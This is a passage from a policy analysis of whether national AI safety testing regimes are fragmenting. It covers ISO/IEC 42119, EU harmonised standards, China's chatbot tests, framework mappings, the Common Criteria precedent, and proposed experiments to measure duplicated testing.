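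The ministry could show whether safety matters by publishing each team's safety score and how much it counts, and by saying whether a team can fail on safety alone. The same information from "AI for All" would show whether its judges assessed safety or stability. Publishing a score for refusing dangerous requests would not reveal any trade secrets bidders may have.

Testing for favoritism requires comparing similar products from different countries. A government could have one laboratory test the products in domestic and foreign bids with the same questions, without telling the scorers who made each product, and publish the results along with the awards. If foreign products regularly scored as well at a similar price and still lost, suppliers would have good grounds for complaint. Governments should also ask companies that read a tender why they didn't bid, since the strongest barriers keep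 foreign companies from bidding at all.

South Korea's Public Procurement Service has a good opportunity to test whether public purchasing turns tests into market rules. It could introduce its AI criteria in some agencies a year before the rest and record how many suppliers take the tests, what they fix, and how many small or foreign firms stop bidding. It could then check whether banks and hospitals that buy the same kinds of product start asking for the same results. If they don't after a year or two, the tests would be a condition of selling to the Korean government but not a rule for the wider market.

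## Are testing standards splitting apart?

If Korea, Singapore and Britain all start asking suppliers for test results, a company that sells in all three may have to go through three sets of tests. That is reasonable if the tests measure different things. If they measure the same thing, two of them are mostly wasted, and if their results differ, buyers won't know which to believe.

Testing is fragmented when people in one country can't use a test result from another to answer the same question about the same model. This can happen in four ways, and each can be legitimate or harmful:

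| What differs | Example | Legitimate if | Harmful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | China tests for political content and Britain doesn't | Laws, languages or values differ | A danger that crosses borders goes untested |
| Methods for the same risk | One team allows one attempt at a hacking task, another allows ten | Testers deliberately check each other's work | Testers don't know about the difference or don't report it |
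| Pass marks | One country requires 90 percent acceptable answers, another 95 | Countries tolerate different amounts of risk | The mark is arbitrary or protects local suppliers |
| Acceptance of results | A regulator makes a company repeat a test it passed abroad | The regulator can't check the foreign tester's work | The regulator has good reason to trust the result and still refuses it |

Countries will keep disagreeing about whether a chatbot may mock a king, and no international committee should settle that for them, but they have much less reason to disagree about whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

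Repeated tests can also fail a good model by chance. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 92 percent of the time, and five countries each require 90 percent on their own random sample of 300 questions. The model has about a 9 percent chance of failing in any one country, but about a 37 percent chance of failing in at least one. If the five countries shared a single test of 1,500 questions, the model would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing.

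### An international standard takes five years

The most direct attempt to make tests alike is ISO/IEC 42119, a series of international standards for testing AI. ETRI, the research organization that houses Korea's AI Safety Institute, led the work on part 2, an overview published in November 2025. Jeon Jong-hong, the ETRI researcher who insists that a standard needs a public procedure, proposed part 2. The procedure took more than five years, so it began before ChatGPT was released.

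Part 2 adapts older standards for software testing to AI. It adds tests of the training data and the trained model, including tests for bias, vulnerability to inputs designed to fool the model, and "drift", a decline in performance after release. Testers are supposed to put the most effort into the biggest risks.

The parts that matter most to national institutes are still to come. Work on part 7, about red teaming, began in March 2025 and should finish in December 2027. Part 8 will cover chatbots and other systems that generate text, including how to test them with benchmarks. ETRI also plans to develop part 10, on ontology (a shared scheme of concepts), and part 11, on benchmarks.

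ETRI presents part 2 as supplying test methods that Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act require. That overstates its role, at least in Europe, because the EU gives special legal weight only to standards it has approved itself. Part 2 is also only an overview, so two institutes could both follow it, choose different questions and scoring rules, and get different results.

### Europe writes its own standards, late

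The EU calls its approved standards "harmonised standards". If a company follows one, authorities presume it has met the matching legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

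The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard was ready by then. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how a company manages quality, not how to test a model. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed it as published in July. It took legal effect later, when the Commission added it to the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates that step to an announcement on October 19.

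The Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind that national institutes mostly test. It refers developers of these models to the code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard.

The European Commission says it prefers to adopt existing international standards where it can, which could have saved time. But it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI in a company, didn't match the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization using AI, while the act protects people's health, safety and rights.

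Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects a few older applicants. A company that thinks only about its own objectives might accept this risk if lawsuits are unlikely. Under the European approach, it must consider the harm to the applicants, even if they never complain. This difference is a legitimate reason for a separate standard, although the company can probably reuse many of the same documents.

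The separation is deliberate but incomplete. The European trade unions' *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024) reports that the European committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. But the committee can still adopt international standards in full, and has done so for basic AI terms. According to Portail Qualité, the European committee had published 18 standards by July 2026 and was developing 35, while the international committee had published 44 and was developing 48.

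To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some drafts could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. Any comments from the consultation would wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on November 27 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed. Foreign governments will find it easier to accept a European standard if they can see who wrote it and why.

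For now, Europe's main problem is missing standards rather than incompatible ones. Until the standards are ready, two developers may use quite different methods to show that they meet the same European rule.

### China has separate tests but shares some standards

The clearest case of a separate national standard is China's required test for public chatbots, which has its own set of risks to test for and its own pass marks. China has also issued national standards for the security of training data and data labeling, and a mandatory standard for marking AI-generated content.

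But China also takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and in 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. A Chinese company can therefore manage AI by the same standard as a British one, even though its chatbot is tested very differently. In this respect China has stayed closer to the international standards than the EU.

Chinese researchers also study many of the dangers that worry the British institute. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a voluntary framework in 2025 that covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They released a second version in July 2026. The official test for chatbots therefore makes Chinese and Western testers look further apart than they are.

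That same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. It could eventually promote a separate set of tests, but it doesn't seem to have published any yet.

### Mappings help with paperwork

Countries can also keep their own frameworks and work out where they overlap. In October 2023, Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published a mapping between Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Singapore later mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. Japan and NIST did a similar comparison of their guidance in 2024.

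A mapping matches the items in one framework with those in another. If a company has already recorded who can switch off its system for one framework, it can use that record to answer a similar question in the other. This saves work, but it doesn't make test results equivalent or oblige an American buyer to accept a Singaporean report.

*Position* (2026), a paper on interoperability, proposes going further by putting risk information into a common machine-readable format, so that companies could use the same file under several countries' rules. The paper also calls for more research into how to test AI, which is necessary because a common format can't make a poor test reliable.

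The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023, takes a looser approach. Developers voluntarily answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round in 2025. The OECD hopes this will make developers' safety measures easier to compare, but two companies can both report using red teaming even if one does far more of it than the other.

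The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and added one on generative AI in 2025. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes OECD workshops in Tokyo and Bangkok where governments from the region wanted help putting such principles into practice. They asked how to set priorities and get ministries to work together. A country at this stage has few tests of its own that could conflict with anyone else's, so this is a good time to offer it shared ones.

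On a smaller scale, INPACE Hub's *EU-Korea Digital Partnership* (2026) announced a September event in Seoul with a competition to try out standards for measuring data quality. Korean and European standards bodies were among the organizers. The event and the Network's guidance on automated tests suggest that technical cooperation continues even where laws differ.

### A comparison of 24 countries

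*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 study by the World Internet Conference, is the broadest comparison. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Contributors outside the Chinese writing group included the British Standards Institution, Huawei and Tencent.

The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. Based on the answers, they graded each country on 22 indicators, from S (the best) to D, but gave no overall score. S and A both count as "relatively stable arrangements".

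| Indicator | Countries with an S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| International participation and shared standards | 14 of 24 |
| Red teaming, system tests and safety audits | Fewer than 40 percent |
| Mutual recognition, disputes and enforcement across borders | Fewer than 30 percent |

The grades for standards don't show whether countries' standards are diverging, because a country gets the same credit for copying an international standard as for writing its own. But an A also requires taking part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. All 16 countries therefore help write the same international standards, which is a modest sign of convergence.

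The low figure for mutual recognition is weak evidence that countries refuse each other's tests, because the indicator mostly measures enforcement. To get an A, a country needs joint investigations with other countries, rulings on foreign AI providers, and a way to handle disputes or control market access, but it doesn't need to accept any foreign certificates. A country that had only joined an international arrangement for recognizing accreditation would get a D.

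At most nine of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for red teaming, which suggests that a lack of tests is currently a bigger problem than conflicts between them.

### What it costs companies

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that competing standards and certificates raise companies' costs. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't support it with figures. No public study seems to have measured how much AI companies spend repeating the same test in different countries.

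The best-known estimate for Europe is a forecast the Commission made in 2021, three years before the act became law. The Commission expected a company to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the rules for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on checks. The estimate doesn't separate European requirements from work a company would have to do elsewhere anyway.

Companies really have delayed or withheld AI products in some markets, but the known cases have other causes:

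- Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, about four months after Britain and the United States, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
- Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones until 2025 and blamed competition law.
- Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer its coming multimodal models in the EU. Its main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training.
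- Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 because of American export controls.

These cases show that companies will leave a market, at least for a while, if they dislike its rules or can't comply, but not that incompatible safety tests have driven any away. Companies also have a reason to blame regulators for delays partly caused by unfinished software or a lack of computing power.

### What happened with Common Criteria

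Security testers have faced many of the same problems. In 1998, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to accept each other's Common Criteria certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. About 30 countries now take part, including Korea, Japan and Singapore.

The arrangement works because its members use the same standard and test method and inspect each other's certification bodies. Countries that don't issue certificates can still join and accept certificates from those that do. Members may refuse a certificate on national security grounds, which probably made the arrangement easier to sign.

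Trust was harder to maintain for more thorough tests. Common Criteria has seven levels, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how secure it is. Members originally recognized one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products tested against detailed requirements they wrote together. They wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce. Some European countries kept a separate agreement for higher levels, and China never joined.

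AI testers have an even harder job than testers of security products. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product, which may need to be checked again if the company changes it, and AI developers change their products all the time. National institutes also care most about dangerous capabilities, which take deep and partly secret tests. Mutual recognition of security products worked least well for this kind of testing.

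Kim Myung-joo's hope that other countries will accept Korean results is therefore most realistic for simple, public tests. If Korea and Singapore used the same questions and scoring rules and let each other observe their testing, they could probably accept each other's results for ordinary chatbots. They would need much more trust to accept each other's results on biological weapons risks.

Medical regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have a program in which one audit of a manufacturer covers all five countries' requirements. Each regulator then decides for itself what to do with the report. A similar program for AI could let countries share a test while each sets its own pass mark.

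### Which kinds of fragmentation exist today

Countries test for different risks. Most of these differences are legitimate, because China's political questions and Korea's questions about jeonse fraud come from different laws and societies. Local tests become harmful if they displace tests for shared dangers such as hacking. The World Internet Conference's figures suggest that many countries lack tests for shared dangers, but not that local tests are the reason.

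Differences in method are also well documented, and they do the most harm. The Network's members encountered them in their first exercise, even on school math. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI testing generally, where the lack of standard methods makes evidence hard for others to verify or reproduce. Two laboratories in the same city could disagree as much as two in different countries. Testing methods have yet to converge anywhere, so these differences are not mainly a split along national borders.

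Conflicts over pass marks are mostly a future problem, because Korea, Japan, Singapore and the EU have no general pass marks to conflict with China's. Korea and the EU set different compute thresholds, but these determine which companies have duties, not whether a model passes.

A single pass mark for all AI would make little sense. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that general standards can't set thresholds that suit every sector, and that separate standards should set them for uses such as medical advice or driving. Countries could then agree on a pass mark for medical chatbots without having to agree on one for other uses.

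There is little evidence of countries refusing each other's test results, mainly because hardly anyone has asked them to accept any. China comes closest, since companies must meet its standard whatever tests they have passed abroad. No other government seems to have publicly rejected a foreign safety test of an AI model when the test was as good as its own. Governments don't seem to have formal agreements to accept such tests either, so whether they accept them will matter more as more public buyers ask for certificates. The companies' planned standards body could complicate matters by adding a private certificate, or simplify them if governments accept the certificate.

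### How to measure the rest

An experiment could show whether results differ because of the tests or because of the testers. Teams in Korea, Singapore and China would each run all three countries' tests on the same open-weight model. If the three teams got similar scores on the Korean test but the model did much worse on the Chinese one, the tests would measure different things. If the teams got different scores on the Korean test, they would need to fix their methods before the countries discussed recognizing one another's results.

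The researchers could apply different pass marks to the same nine scores to see how often the verdict changed. They would then show a regulator in each country the foreign results and ask which it would accept in place of its own test. A regulator that refused would have to give a reason, such as a local risk the foreign test didn't cover or doubts about the foreign team. If it still refused after the team had dealt with the problem, that would be good evidence of harmful fragmentation.

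To measure the extra work and delays, companies would have to record, for every launch, which tests they repeated, how many hours this took, and how long each country delayed the product and why. An independent auditor should check the records and publish totals without naming the companies. Europe's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring take effect in December 2027, so companies that start now would have about a year of records from before the change to compare with later ones.
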